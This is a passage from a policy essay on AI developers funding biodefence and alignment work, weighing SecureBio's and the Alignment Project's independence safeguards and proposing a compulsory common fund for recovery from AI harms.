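Defenders of developer funding reply that society needs protection no matter what any one company does. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the intelligence age* argues that as AI becomes more capable and widely available, societies need to strengthen their resilience faster than AI increases the risk. SecureBio, which accepted the Foundation's money, likewise wants defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards. Even if OpenAI stopped developing new models, its competitors' models could still help someone create a pathogen, and early detection would still be valuable.

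Recipients have also tried to protect their independence. SecureBio has an obvious conflict of interest because it evaluates the biological risks of models from OpenAI and other developers. The grant pays only for SecureBio's detection work, which has separate leaders and budgets from its evaluation team. It does not restrict what anyone at the organisation may publish. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project on the understanding that the UK AI Security Institute would keep its existing process for choosing projects.

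These safeguards protect well against open interference with a finding, but less well against self-censorship, because an organisation that hopes for another grant may soften its criticism without being asked. SecureBio's terms also do not limit the donor's choice of subject. The Alignment Project goes further because a public institute runs the selection, but its subject is still prevention.

Developers could pay into a similar common fund for recovery. An independent board that includes people AI has harmed would decide whether the next grant goes to pathogen detection, legal aid or caseworkers. If contributions were compulsory, developers could not threaten to leave when the board funded an investigation they disliked. Their contributions should not reduce what they owe to the people their systems harm, or a developer could treat its contribution as the price of causing damage.
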